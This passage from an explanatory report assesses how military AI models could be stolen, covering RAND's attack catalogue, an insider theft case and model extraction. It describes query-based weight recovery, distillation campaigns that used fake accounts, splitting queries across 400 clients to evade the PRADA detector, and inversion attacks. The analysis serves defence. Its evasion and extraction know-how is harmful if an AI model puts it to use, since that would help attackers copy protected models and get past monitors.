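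Their view of drones is a reason for caution about extending the theory to cheap equipment. When Gady (2019) interviewed them both for The Diplomat in *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, Mauro Gilli said that talk of drone wars had "almost completely faded away" and that reliable drones were much harder to develop than most people admitted. Drones have since become central to the war in Ukraine. Scharre (2026) argues that affordable drones and AI are now spreading to smaller states and armed groups, and that the United States will not have the kind of lead it once had in stealth. Small drones can be made from parts that anyone can order, so complexity protects them far less than it protects a stealth fighter.

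### Weights and algorithmic insights

A thief might also steal the knowledge of how to make better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, calls this knowledge "algorithmic insights". The term covers new techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, from ways of cleaning training data to methods for running a finished model on fewer chips.

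A thief can use stolen weights at once. Using a stolen insight requires training a model, but the insight can improve every model the thief trains from then on. The RAND report gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who had learned the method before it was published would still have had to train a model, but could then have made it much easier to use.

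How much insights are worth in general can be put in numbers. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. After *m* months, the requirement falls to

*C*(*m*) = *C*(0) × 2^(−*m*/8)

A laboratory whose methods are two years behind therefore needs eight times (2³) as much computing power for the same result. If it stole everything its rivals had learned in those two years, it could make up for having one-eighth as many chips. That is an upper limit, because no single theft would capture everything and some of what was stolen would not suit the thief's equipment.

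The Chinese company DeepSeek shows how much good methods can achieve, whatever their origin. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several tests, despite being trained with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. Project Ploughshares' *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI* describes R1's release as a shock to analysts who had assumed that China trailed by several years in military AI. But the often-quoted cost of $5.6 million covered only the final training run. Analysts put the company's spending on hardware at well over $500 million, so good methods did not remove the need for expensive hardware.

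Insights are harder to guard than weights because a developer can keep weights on a few secure servers, while insights are also in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Experts at a RAND workshop pointed out that even the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is simple enough to leak in a conversation at a party. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a defector could have explained only a small part of it. One well-placed AI researcher may know something that saves a rival months, although large training systems run to tens of thousands of lines of code and are harder for one person to memorize.

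Theft of weights and theft of methods can overlap, because someone with the weights may be able to work out some of the methods used to produce them. Theft of the weights is usually the more immediate worry for military users, since an armed force at war needs a working system more urgently than a research programme.

### When a free model will do

A stolen model benefits the thief only to the extent that it is better than the best model available without theft. For general language models, AISI estimates that gap at four to seven months, which is fairly small. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023. If a stolen model and a free one take equally long to put into service, theft gives the thief a lead of about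 seven months, and keeping that lead requires stealing again.

China's armed forces have already shown interest in AI models that are free to download. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by Chinese researchers, some from the military's main research academy. They had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama, with 13 billion weights, into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Meta's terms forbade military use, but Meta had no way to enforce them once the researchers had the file. The paper described research, and it is not known whether any military unit used the tool.

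The evidence of demand is somewhat better. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding a dozen procurement notices from that year in which Chinese military bodies mentioned DeepSeek. A notice shows what a unit wanted to buy, not that the product worked. Still, a Chinese headquarters that wants a chatbot to summarise documents has little reason to steal one from the Pentagon.

Free models can be much further behind the best models in one skill than they are on average. A few months' lead with a model like Mythos Preview could be very valuable to an intelligence service. A spy who wants to study the exact model an enemy uses also can't rely on a free one, because an attack that works on one chatbot may fail on another. Free models also lack what an armed force has taught its own models from secret data. CSET makes a similar distinction, as it considers sensitive military data sets and models trained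 for specific military purposes to be useful targets for export controls.

### Which military models are worth stealing

The claim that software is easier to steal than hardware is strongest for models that guide cheap drones. Such a model might keep a drone on a moving vehicle after jamming has cut the radio link. If it runs on a commercial camera and a small commercial computer, a thief can buy the same parts and copy the file onto thousands of drones. The thief may need to retrain the model for new targets, but most of the development work is already done. An armed group with no AI engineers would gain more from this than China, which can train such a model itself.

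Models that are very good at hacking are also worth stealing, at least for a while. They need data-centre chips, so only states and rich organisations can use stolen copies, but they need no special sensors and very little military data. They attack ordinary computers, as EternalBlue did. A stolen model becomes less useful as open-weight models catch up and defenders repair the flaws it exploits, though repairs may take longer than seven months in slow-moving weapons programmes.

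The stolen truck detector would be mediocre in the thief's own drones, because it was trained on different trucks from the ones the thief wants to find and on images from a different camera. It would be excellent for learning how to hide from the original fleet until the owner changes the model, and perhaps for some time after that.

A thief would gain little by stealing a general chatbot such as those on GenAI.mil, because good models are available for free. The prompts and documents on the platform would interest a spy far more. Command-and-control software such as Maven Smart System is harder to reuse. Its models depend on feeds from American sensors, links to American units and staff who know how to work with the results. A thief who copied the whole system would have to replace all of these before using it to direct strikes.

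## Theft of model files by intruders and insiders

How hard a model is to steal depends on where its copies are and who can open them. Before a commercial language model reaches a classified network, it has usually been in at least four other places: a training cluster, a storage system, the computers of the developer's staff and the servers that run it for ordinary customers.

### Where the file is and who can reach it

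A training cluster is a group of servers, often with thousands of chips, that share the work of training one model. The training program saves a complete copy of the weights at intervals so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. A copy saved late in training is nearly as good as the finished model. The engineers who run the training and the administrators who maintain the cluster can access these copies. If the developer rents the cluster, some of those administrators work for a cloud provider.

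The finished file goes into storage, along with backups and some earlier saves. Anyone with permission to read that storage can copy the files, and so can an intruder with an administrator's account for the control plane. A team may guard the current version closely but neglect last month's, which is almost as useful to a thief.

Researchers then train the model further, testers look for faults, and engineers store it at lower precision so that it runs faster. They can do this on central servers, but copying the file to their own machines is often more convenient. A terabyte file is awkward to keep on a laptop, but the 25-megabyte truck detector would fit on any laptop, and an engineer at the contractor could take it home without thinking about it.

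To serve customers, the developer copies the weights to inference servers, perhaps in several data centres. Millions of people may send prompts to these servers. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) point out that most uses of a model do not require free access to the file. They therefore consider weights easier to protect than the model's design, which is much smaller and has to be known by many researchers and engineers. A thief may also be able to infer the design from the structure of the weights, so keeping the design secret adds little protection once the weights have been stolen.

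The serving software still has to accept messages from those customers, and a flaw in it can expose the file. In 2025 the security company Wiz found such a flaw in Nvidia's server software that would have let attackers run malicious programs on the server and steal weights. *America's Endangered AI* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay carried by QOSHE, reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before Wiz found it.

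Some customers cannot send data outside their own networks, so the developer installs the model there. The customer's administrators then control a copy that the developer may be unable to monitor.

### RAND's catalogue of attacks

The RAND report lists 38 methods, which it calls attack vectors, that could help someone steal weights. It divides them into nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
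|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the victim has not patched |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Planting a weakness in its encryption |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the file |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Building a copy from the model's answers |
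| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Crossing an air gap |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking in with weapons |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Using a vendor that has access to information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Most of these attack methods are ordinary hacking or espionage, and RAND found that attackers had used the vast majority of them in the real world. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The variety makes defense harder, because a laboratory that stops every malicious program can still lose the model weights to an administrator who takes a bribe.

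RAND also sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity. OC1 covers amateurs, as well as more experienced hackers who attack at random. OC2 covers professional hackers who put moderate effort into an attack or do not care much who the victim is. OC3 covers famous criminal groups, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist organisations and disgruntled employees. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state hackers and intelligence agencies, which they can carry out more than 100 times a year. OC5 covers the few top-priority operations of the most capable states, in which a team prepares for one particular target. The same agency can therefore count as OC4 in one operation and OC5 in another.

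Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably infeasible for attackers at OC1 to OC3 but feasible for those at OC4 or OC5. These eight are a greater concern for an armed force than for most companies, because its normal opponents are foreign intelligence services.

### Passwords, employees and suppliers

RAND usually assigned a defence to the lowest of its five security levels whose attackers could carry out the attack it guards against. A defence's level therefore shows which class of attacker RAND thought capable of the attack, but only roughly, because RAND placed some defences for other reasons, such as to provide a second layer.

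By this reading, even OC1 attackers can use stolen credentials. RAND asks for good password practices and a second proof of identity even at its lowest security level, which aims to stop only amateurs. Cimpanu (2026), in *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs*, reported that one campaign had collected more than 50,000 keys, tokens and other secrets from over 400 organisations, including Harvard University and the investment firm SoftBank. However, a stolen key gives access only to what its owner could access. An amateur with the key to a web server still has many steps to complete before reaching the model weights, and a more capable attacker is better at completing them.

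An employee with permission to read a model file can steal it without exploiting any flaw, and the logs may record only normal use. RAND's experts disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger. RAND's second security level does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system protected only to that level. The third level adds a programme against insider threats. Bribing an employee falls under OC3, but states can also apply pressure that few criminals can. The Foreign Affairs essay cites press reports that Chinese and Russian intelligence services blackmail technology workers or start romances with them to get information.

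A supplier compromise is harder to assign to a single level because the term covers different kinds of attack. At the first level, RAND asks organisations to check the reputation of outside software. This fits the "torchtriton" case, where the attacker only had to upload a package under a familiar name. Reviews of vendors' security begin at the second level, so breaking in through a vendor seems to require OC2. At the third level, RAND asks organisations to monitor the entire supply chain, including air conditioners. Military projects such as NGC2 have many suppliers that an attacker could target.

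### How RAND made its estimates

For the RAND study, researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and other fields, but did not try to steal a model themselves. Experts scored how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 for low to 5 for high. RAND then showed them the draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could debate each other. It rejected any claim that an attack was infeasible for a class if attackers in that class had already carried it out.

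Consulting experts is a reasonable way to collect knowledge that is partly secret, but the agreement may look broader than it was. Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. RAND calls the final scores a "center of mass" of opinion, not an average. Experts also disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 attackers than about weaker ones, so the estimates are least certain for the attackers that matter most to an armed force.

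The scores apply to an average technology company with basic security, not to a military network. An attack also counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain, so a score is not the chance of stealing the model. If a theft requires three steps, and each has a 50% chance of success once the previous one has worked, the whole theft has a 12.5% chance of success (0.5³).

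The estimates may also be too low. RAND expects states to have methods its experts don't know about. It also warns against judging an attack by its price. A way into the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one can reuse it for very little. The experts gave their scores in or before 2024, two years before a model first completed AISI's simulated attack. If such models let a criminal group do what once required an intelligence service, some vectors now belong to a lower class. In 2026 RAND used the same five classes for algorithmic insights and counted 44 vectors.

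### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft from an AI company involved confidential files, not model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on software for its AI supercomputers. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he uploaded the files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023.

The US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026) reports that Ding stole more than 2,000 pages describing Google's own AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began setting up another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build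 an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Google was slow to notice the alleged theft. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reported that an internal investigator confronted the accused employee in December 2023 about his uploads, more than 18 months after the first one. He downloaded the files to his own computer that month and resigned less than two weeks later.

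A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at the trial linked Ding's colleagues in China to the government. There was also no sign that Ding intended to give the secrets to a Chinese official. The Foreign Affairs essay says he passed the secrets to Chinese companies, but in the Justice Department's account of the evidence, the files reached only his own cloud account and computer.

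On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison for the theft. The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too low. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes him as calling the theft a "systematic, brazen effort". The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, according to Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that it accused of financing Zhisuan. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reported that MiraclePlus denied having invested.

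Ding's uploads are strong evidence that an insider can keep taking secrets from a very capable technology company for almost a year, but weaker evidence that Ding could have taken a file as large as a language model. A contractor that monitors its network less well than Google did, though, might never notice the theft of a smaller file such as the truck detector.

OpenAI caught a suspected insider faster. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. The Reuters report *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* (2026) says the device was installed around 28 September and discovered on 30 September. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, he had no authority to enter the room. The charge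 is still an allegation. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. A microphone in that room would mainly have picked up discussion of plans and methods, not the weights themselves.

### Two leaks, and no confirmed theft since

Leading models have leaked, but from people who had received them legitimately. Meta announced its language model Llama in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers it had approved. About a week later, someone posted them online for anyone to download. RAND describes the leak as irreversible, since Meta could not recall the copies. The damage to Meta was limited because it released a successor, Llama 2, for public download in July.

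RAND says there was "arguably" a second case, a model from the French company Mistral that appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had given the file to outsiders and trusted them not to share it.

No AI laboratory is publicly known to have had model weights stolen in 2025 or 2026. There is no well-known case at a defence contractor either, but a contractor might not be allowed to disclose the theft of a secret model.

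How much comfort to take from this depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Let *p* be the chance, before looking at the news, that somebody has stolen a leading model, and *q* the chance that such a theft would have come out by now. If there are no reports, the chance that a theft has happened is

*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*)

Suppose *p* is 30%. If nine in ten thefts become public, the lack of reports reduces it to 4%. If only one in ten does, it falls only to 28%. These numbers are illustrations, but for theft by a state the second case is probably closer to the truth, because an intelligence service would want to keep its copy secret. According to RAND, most advanced intruders remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become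 public. The Foreign Affairs essay argues that companies, too, often avoid disclosing breaches because they fear investigations and penalties.

The Llama and Mistral leaks became known because the weights appeared in public. The lack of similar reports since then is fairly good evidence that nobody has publicly leaked the weights of a leading closed model, but very weak evidence that no foreign intelligence service has a copy of one.

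### What changes on a classified network

Most people who could attack a commercial model elsewhere cannot reach it on a classified network. Users need a security clearance, and the air gap makes a stolen password of little use to an outsider. These barriers probably exclude OC1, OC2 and most of the criminals in OC3, but not an insider with a clearance or a state that can cross an air gap. RAND's examples of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security include several US intelligence agencies. EternalBlue, reportedly an NSA program, shows that secret software can leak from such agencies.

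More organisations also have to trust each other. The developer supplies the weights, a cloud company may own the servers, a contractor may connect the model to other software, and the armed force runs the network. Someone has to carry each new version across the air gap, and old versions may stay behind in backups. In a memorandum of October 2026, Emil Michael asked how vendors would reach the Pentagon's data on classified networks. The developer, in turn, is concerned about which of the Pentagon's staff and contractors can reach its weights. It may be able to watch its own servers for suspicious transfers, but it has to rely on the customer's logs for a network it cannot see.

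The classified copy also does nothing to protect the developer's other copies. If the chance of theft in a year is *a* for those copies and *c* for the classified one, and the two are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least one is

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)

If *a* is 5% and *c* is 1%, again as an illustration, the total is 5.95%. Delivering the model to the classified network has raised the risk slightly, and a spy who wants the commercial model would probably do better to try the developer. If the armed force trains the model further on secret data and keeps the new version on the classified network, a thief can get that version only there, so the risk is 1%. The truck detector loses this protection even if the force trains it on a classified network, because every drone has to carry a copy outside that network.

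## Copying a model, or its training data, by querying it

A thief who cannot reach a model's weights may still be able to query the model. With enough answers, the thief can sometimes calculate the weights, or can train a second model to answer in the same way. Researchers call this model extraction. It requires only the ability to send queries and read the answers (black-box access), which developers of commercial models sell to almost anyone with an account. On a classified network, an attacker would first need an insider's access.

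### Solving for the weights

Suppose a simple model estimates the probability *p* that a vehicle is a truck from its length *x*₁ and height *x*₂, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A logistic model does this with two weights and a constant:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*))

The thief wants *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b*. Converting the probability into log-odds, the logarithm of *p* divided by 1 − *p*, removes the exponential:

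ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

Three queries now give three simple equations.

| Query (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.119 | −2 | *b* |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | *w*₁ + *b* |
| (0, 1) | 0.269 | −1 | *w*₂ + *b* |

So *b* is −2, *w*₁ is 3 and *w*₂ is 1. The thief's copy will agree with the original on every vehicle, including those the thief never asked about.

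A logistic model with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 suitable queries are enough to copy it. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied a range of such models perfectly, with 41 queries on average and never more than 113. These queries would have cost less than ten cents on Google's service at the time. The price does not depend on how much data the owner used to train the model.

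Neural networks are harder to copy. Each answer still gives the thief equations, but the unknown weights multiply each other and pass through non-linear functions, so the thief can't solve for them with a formula. The thief instead starts with random weights and adjusts them until the copy reproduces the answers, much as in ordinary training. The copy may behave like the original without having the same weights. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked a network with 2,225 weights, a copy built from 2,225 queries matched it on 98.68% of test inputs, and one built from 11,125 queries matched it on 99.96%.

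That is five queries per weight. At the same ratio, copying the truck detector's 25 million weights would take 125 million queries, and copying a language model with 100 billion weights would take 500 billion. The exact numbers are unreliable because they are extrapolated from a tiny network, but they show why nobody copies a large model this way.

Researchers have since recovered almost exact weights from some small networks by making tiny changes to an input and measuring how the output changes. This doesn't work on a language model, because its input consists of words, which can't be changed by such small amounts. Language models are also far larger, contain more complicated components, and return rounded outputs.

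### Copying the last layer of OpenAI's models

The last layer of a large language model has a simple enough structure to solve for. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) copied this layer from models that OpenAI was selling to the public.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Just before it chooses a token, it has reduced everything it has read to a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is called the model's width. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix *W* to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary:

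scores = *W* × (list of *h* numbers)

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. In Meta's first Llama models, for example, the vocabulary had 32,000 tokens and the width *h* was between 4,096 and 8,192.

In a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, each answer consists of five scores computed from only two numbers. Once the thief has two answers that are not multiples of each other, every later answer is a weighted sum of those two. The thief can therefore find the width of any such model by collecting answers and counting those that are not weighted sums of earlier ones. The same answers also reveal *W*, apart from an unknown *h* × *h* matrix that mixes its columns.

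OpenAI's interface showed probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. But it also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, so the researchers could move the rest of the vocabulary into the top five a few tokens at a time.

OpenAI gave permission for the tests and confirmed the results. Finding the width of two small models, ada and babbage, cost $1 and $2, and copying their last layers cost $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5, finding the width cost $200 and $800. The researchers estimated that copying the last layers of these versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but they did not do it, to keep the weights secure.

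The method copies only this layer, because the layers underneath are non-linear and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend it to them. They also saw no immediate practical use for the copied layer. A rival would learn the model's width, which gives a rough idea of its size, but could not run the model. The finding is more useful to developers, because it shows that two harmless-looking features, adjustable scores and visible probabilities, together exposed part of the weights. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

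### Distillation campaigns against American laboratories

A competitor usually does not need the original weights, only a model with similar abilities. It can get one by distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. For each token, the student's training reduces the loss

*L* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *qᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the teacher gives to token *i* and *qᵢ* is the student's. If the teacher's interface shows only finished text, the student sees which token the teacher chose but not how close the alternatives came. It then needs more examples, but the method still works. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

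In 2026 American companies accused Chinese companies of copying their models by querying them on a huge scale without permission. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter of 12 February in which OpenAI told a House committee about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June Anthropic made a similar accusation against the technology company Alibaba in a letter to two senators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave a much higher figure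 for Alibaba.

| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Disclosed in |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | February |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | February |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | February |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million (April to June) | June |
| Alibaba | over 151 million (May to July) | September |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so either the traffic rose steeply in the summer or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

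Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the laboratories reached the model through resellers who opened accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Alibaba's requests included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, which gives a student model more to learn from than the answer alone.

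According to Anthropic, some laboratories also sent Claude people's conversations with other chatbots, and a few of these contained sensitive material from companies and state-affiliated users. Someone who typed a secret into one company's chatbot could therefore have unknowingly passed it to a second company.

The US government backed the accusations on 8 September. The NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named these four companies and two others, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among the targets, MeriTalk reported. According to Caixin Global (2026), the agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

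None of the three laboratories accused in February had responded when TechInformed covered the story. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when it published Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. That article quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation. China's embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said Beijing "attaches great importance" to intellectual property (TechRadar, 2026). In September, China rejected the accusations again and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

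Critics also accuse the American laboratories of hypocrisy, since they trained on books and web pages without asking the owners. This is a fair criticism when judging the ethics of distillation, but it is not evidence about whether the campaigns took place. The Chinese replies dispute the motive and the word "theft" more than the numbers.

The numbers come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders cannot check. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter and cites the campaigns as a reason for controls on chip exports. And a count of exchanges does not measure how much a student model improved. DeepSeek, whose models had alarmed American analysts the most, accounted for under 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February.

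Distillation matters to an armed force mainly because it can improve an enemy's general-purpose models. Chinese military bodies have mentioned DeepSeek in procurement notices, so skills learned from Claude could reach them through an ordinary purchase. Restricting access appears to help. Anthropic said it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. However, a laboratory could still buy records of other people's conversations with such a model.

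### Why watching one client at a time fails

Operators of a military network could look for signs of extraction in the pattern of queries. Someone copying a model tends to send unusual inputs, chosen to reveal as much as possible about it, while an ordinary user sends inputs that arise in their work. PRADA, a detector introduced in 2018, measures how much a client's successive queries differ and raises an alarm if the distribution of those differences departs from the expected bell curve.

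Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, tested whether an attacker with many accounts could get past PRADA. Several of them work for the defence company Thales, and they presented the study at a military communications conference. They attacked a small network that reads handwritten digits, a standard subject for such tests. The simulated attacker could make up to 2,500 queries, and PRADA began analysing a client only after that client's 50th query.

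They scored the defence by its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, and its recall, the share of attack queries it caught. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client | 100% | 46.2% | 63.2% |
| 400 clients, each watched separately | none (no correct alarms) | 0% | 0% |
| 400 clients, all watched together | 100% | 83.1% | 90.8% |
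| Clients watched together, 99% of traffic harmless | 1.0% | 99.3% | 2.0% |

The second result arose because the attack, split among 400 clients, needed only six or seven queries from each, and the detector needs at least 50 from a client. In general, *K* queries spread evenly over *N* clients go undetected if *K*/*N* is below the detector's minimum, so a little over 50 clients would have been enough here. Lowering the minimum would help only slightly, because a statistical test on a handful of queries reveals little.

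Pooling the queries from all clients made the attack detectable again, until the attacker hid it among harmless queries. When 99% of the traffic is harmless, a detector that flags every query has 1% precision and 100% recall. PRADA came close to doing this, so its alarms were useless. However, hiding the attack this way required the attacker to send about 250,000 queries instead of 2,500.

The study covers only one defence from 2018 and one very easy recognition task, and it gives no figure for how good the stolen copy was. Schwarzer and colleagues recommend judging how much information all the queries together extract from the model, but they did not build a system to do this.

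Still, Anthropic says it has seen both of the attacker's tricks in practice, with campaigns using thousands of accounts and mixing their traffic with other customers' requests. It also says it caught the campaigns partly through evidence that PRADA ignores, such as shared payment methods and coordinated activity across accounts. A classified network has a further advantage because each account should belong to a known person with a clearance. An outsider could not open 400 accounts and would have to take over dozens of machines or logins, and each takeover might set off some other alarm.

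### What the defences cost legitimate users

Every defence against extraction takes something away from the people the model is for.

| Defence | Effect on someone copying the model | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Return answers without probabilities | Up to 100 times more queries in tests on small models | Users cannot tell a confident answer from a doubtful one |
| Stop users adjusting token scores | Blocks the 2024 attack on the last layer | Developers lose a way to restrict or steer the output |
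| Add random noise to the scores | Can block the 2024 attack if there is enough noise | The model becomes less useful |
| Limit the number of queries | Slows one account, but not many accounts together | Heavy users get cut off, and a limit across accounts means tracking everyone's queries |
| Raise an alarm at suspicious patterns | Catches careless attackers | False alarms delay or block honest users |
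| Check customers' identities | Makes fake accounts harder to open | Students, researchers and new companies face extra checks |

Hiding probabilities would be awkward for the truck detector, because its operator's software uses them to decide which boxes to show. The server could apply the threshold itself and send only the boxes, but then an operator searching for a well-hidden vehicle could not lower the threshold to see the low-probability ones. Hiding a language model's probabilities does not affect most users, since they only read the text.

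Query limits may be harder to justify in a military headquarters than in a company. A company that wrongly cuts off a customer loses some goodwill, but an analyst who is cut off during an attack may miss something important. An armed force would do better to let users with unusual activity continue and have someone check that activity the same day. This is easier for an armed force than for a company because it knows who its users are.

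### Preparing attacks on a copy

An attacker can also use a copy to practice fooling the original model. This takes many attempts, and failed attempts on the original may alert its owner. The attacker can instead test inputs privately on the copy, then use only those that fooled the copy against the original.

This succeeds surprisingly often because an attack does not require an exact copy. Recall the detector whose truck score was a weighted sum of 1,000 pixels, where an attacker who knew the sign of every weight could lower the score by 0.5. Suppose the attacker has only a copy, which gives the right sign for a fraction *a* of the pixels. Every wrong sign cancels out a right one, so the score falls by

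0.5 × (2*a* − 1)

If the copy is right for 85% of the pixels, the score falls by 0.35, so a truck that scored 0.9 drops to 0.55, below the operator's threshold of 0.6. If the copy is right for only half of them, it is no better than guessing and the attack has no effect.

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues gave the best-known early demonstration in 2017. They trained a substitute model on the answers of a handwritten-digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, then altered pictures until the substitute misclassified them. About 84% of these pictures also fooled MetaMind's classifier, but a rate for handwritten digits is weak evidence of how the attack would work on vehicles filmed from the air. Attack methods have improved since. In preliminary tests for their 2026 study, Schwarzer and colleagues found that pictures made with a newer method transferred from substitute to target substantially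 better than those made with the method used in the original PRADA study, although they did not publish the rates.

Among military models, an intrusion detector is probably the easiest to query. Anyone who can send traffic to the network can often see whether a connection gets through, and each result reveals one of the model's decisions. The attacker learns only yes or no, so copying the model takes many more attempts, and the blocked ones may draw attention. An enemy on the ground can't see the truck detector's outputs unless they capture a drone and can run the detector themselves.

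### Recovering pictures from a model

In model inversion, an attacker uses a model to recover information about its training data. The attacker looks for the input that the model considers the best possible example of a class *i*:

*x*\* = the *x* that maximises *fᵢ*(*x*)

Here *fᵢ*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives to class *i*. The attacker starts from a blank picture and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise this probability. Fredrikson and colleagues showed in 2015 that this could produce recognisable faces from a facial recognition model.

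Inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model, works best when the attacker has the model's weights, so an attacker may copy the model first. By one estimate, recovering a single face through queries alone took about 20,600 queries, and recovering the faces of all 40 people in the training set would take more than 800,000. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to build a copy of the model, then recovered all 40 faces from the copy without querying the original again.

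Faces are easier for the attacker because each class is one person, so the best example of the class looks like somebody in the training pictures. The truck detector's training data puts thousands of different trucks in one class, so inverting the detector would be more likely to produce a blurred, generic truck than a frame from a secret flight.

The only test on military pictures so far described in detail points the same way. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, built a tool that attacks a model and scores how much it gives away. West Point, the US Army's academy, sponsored the work, and one of the researchers was Nathaniel Bastian, who runs DARPA's SABER programme. The tool reconstructs pictures for each class and then takes four measurements:

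- whether a separate classifier puts the reconstructed pictures in the right class (quality loss)
- whether written descriptions of the pictures, generated by another model, point to the right class (feature loss)
- whether a model that matches pictures to words can name the class (label loss)
- whether a classifier trained further on the pictures can recognise the real training data (model stealing loss)

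The average of the four is the risk score. The researchers count anything below 55% as low risk and anything above 65% as high.

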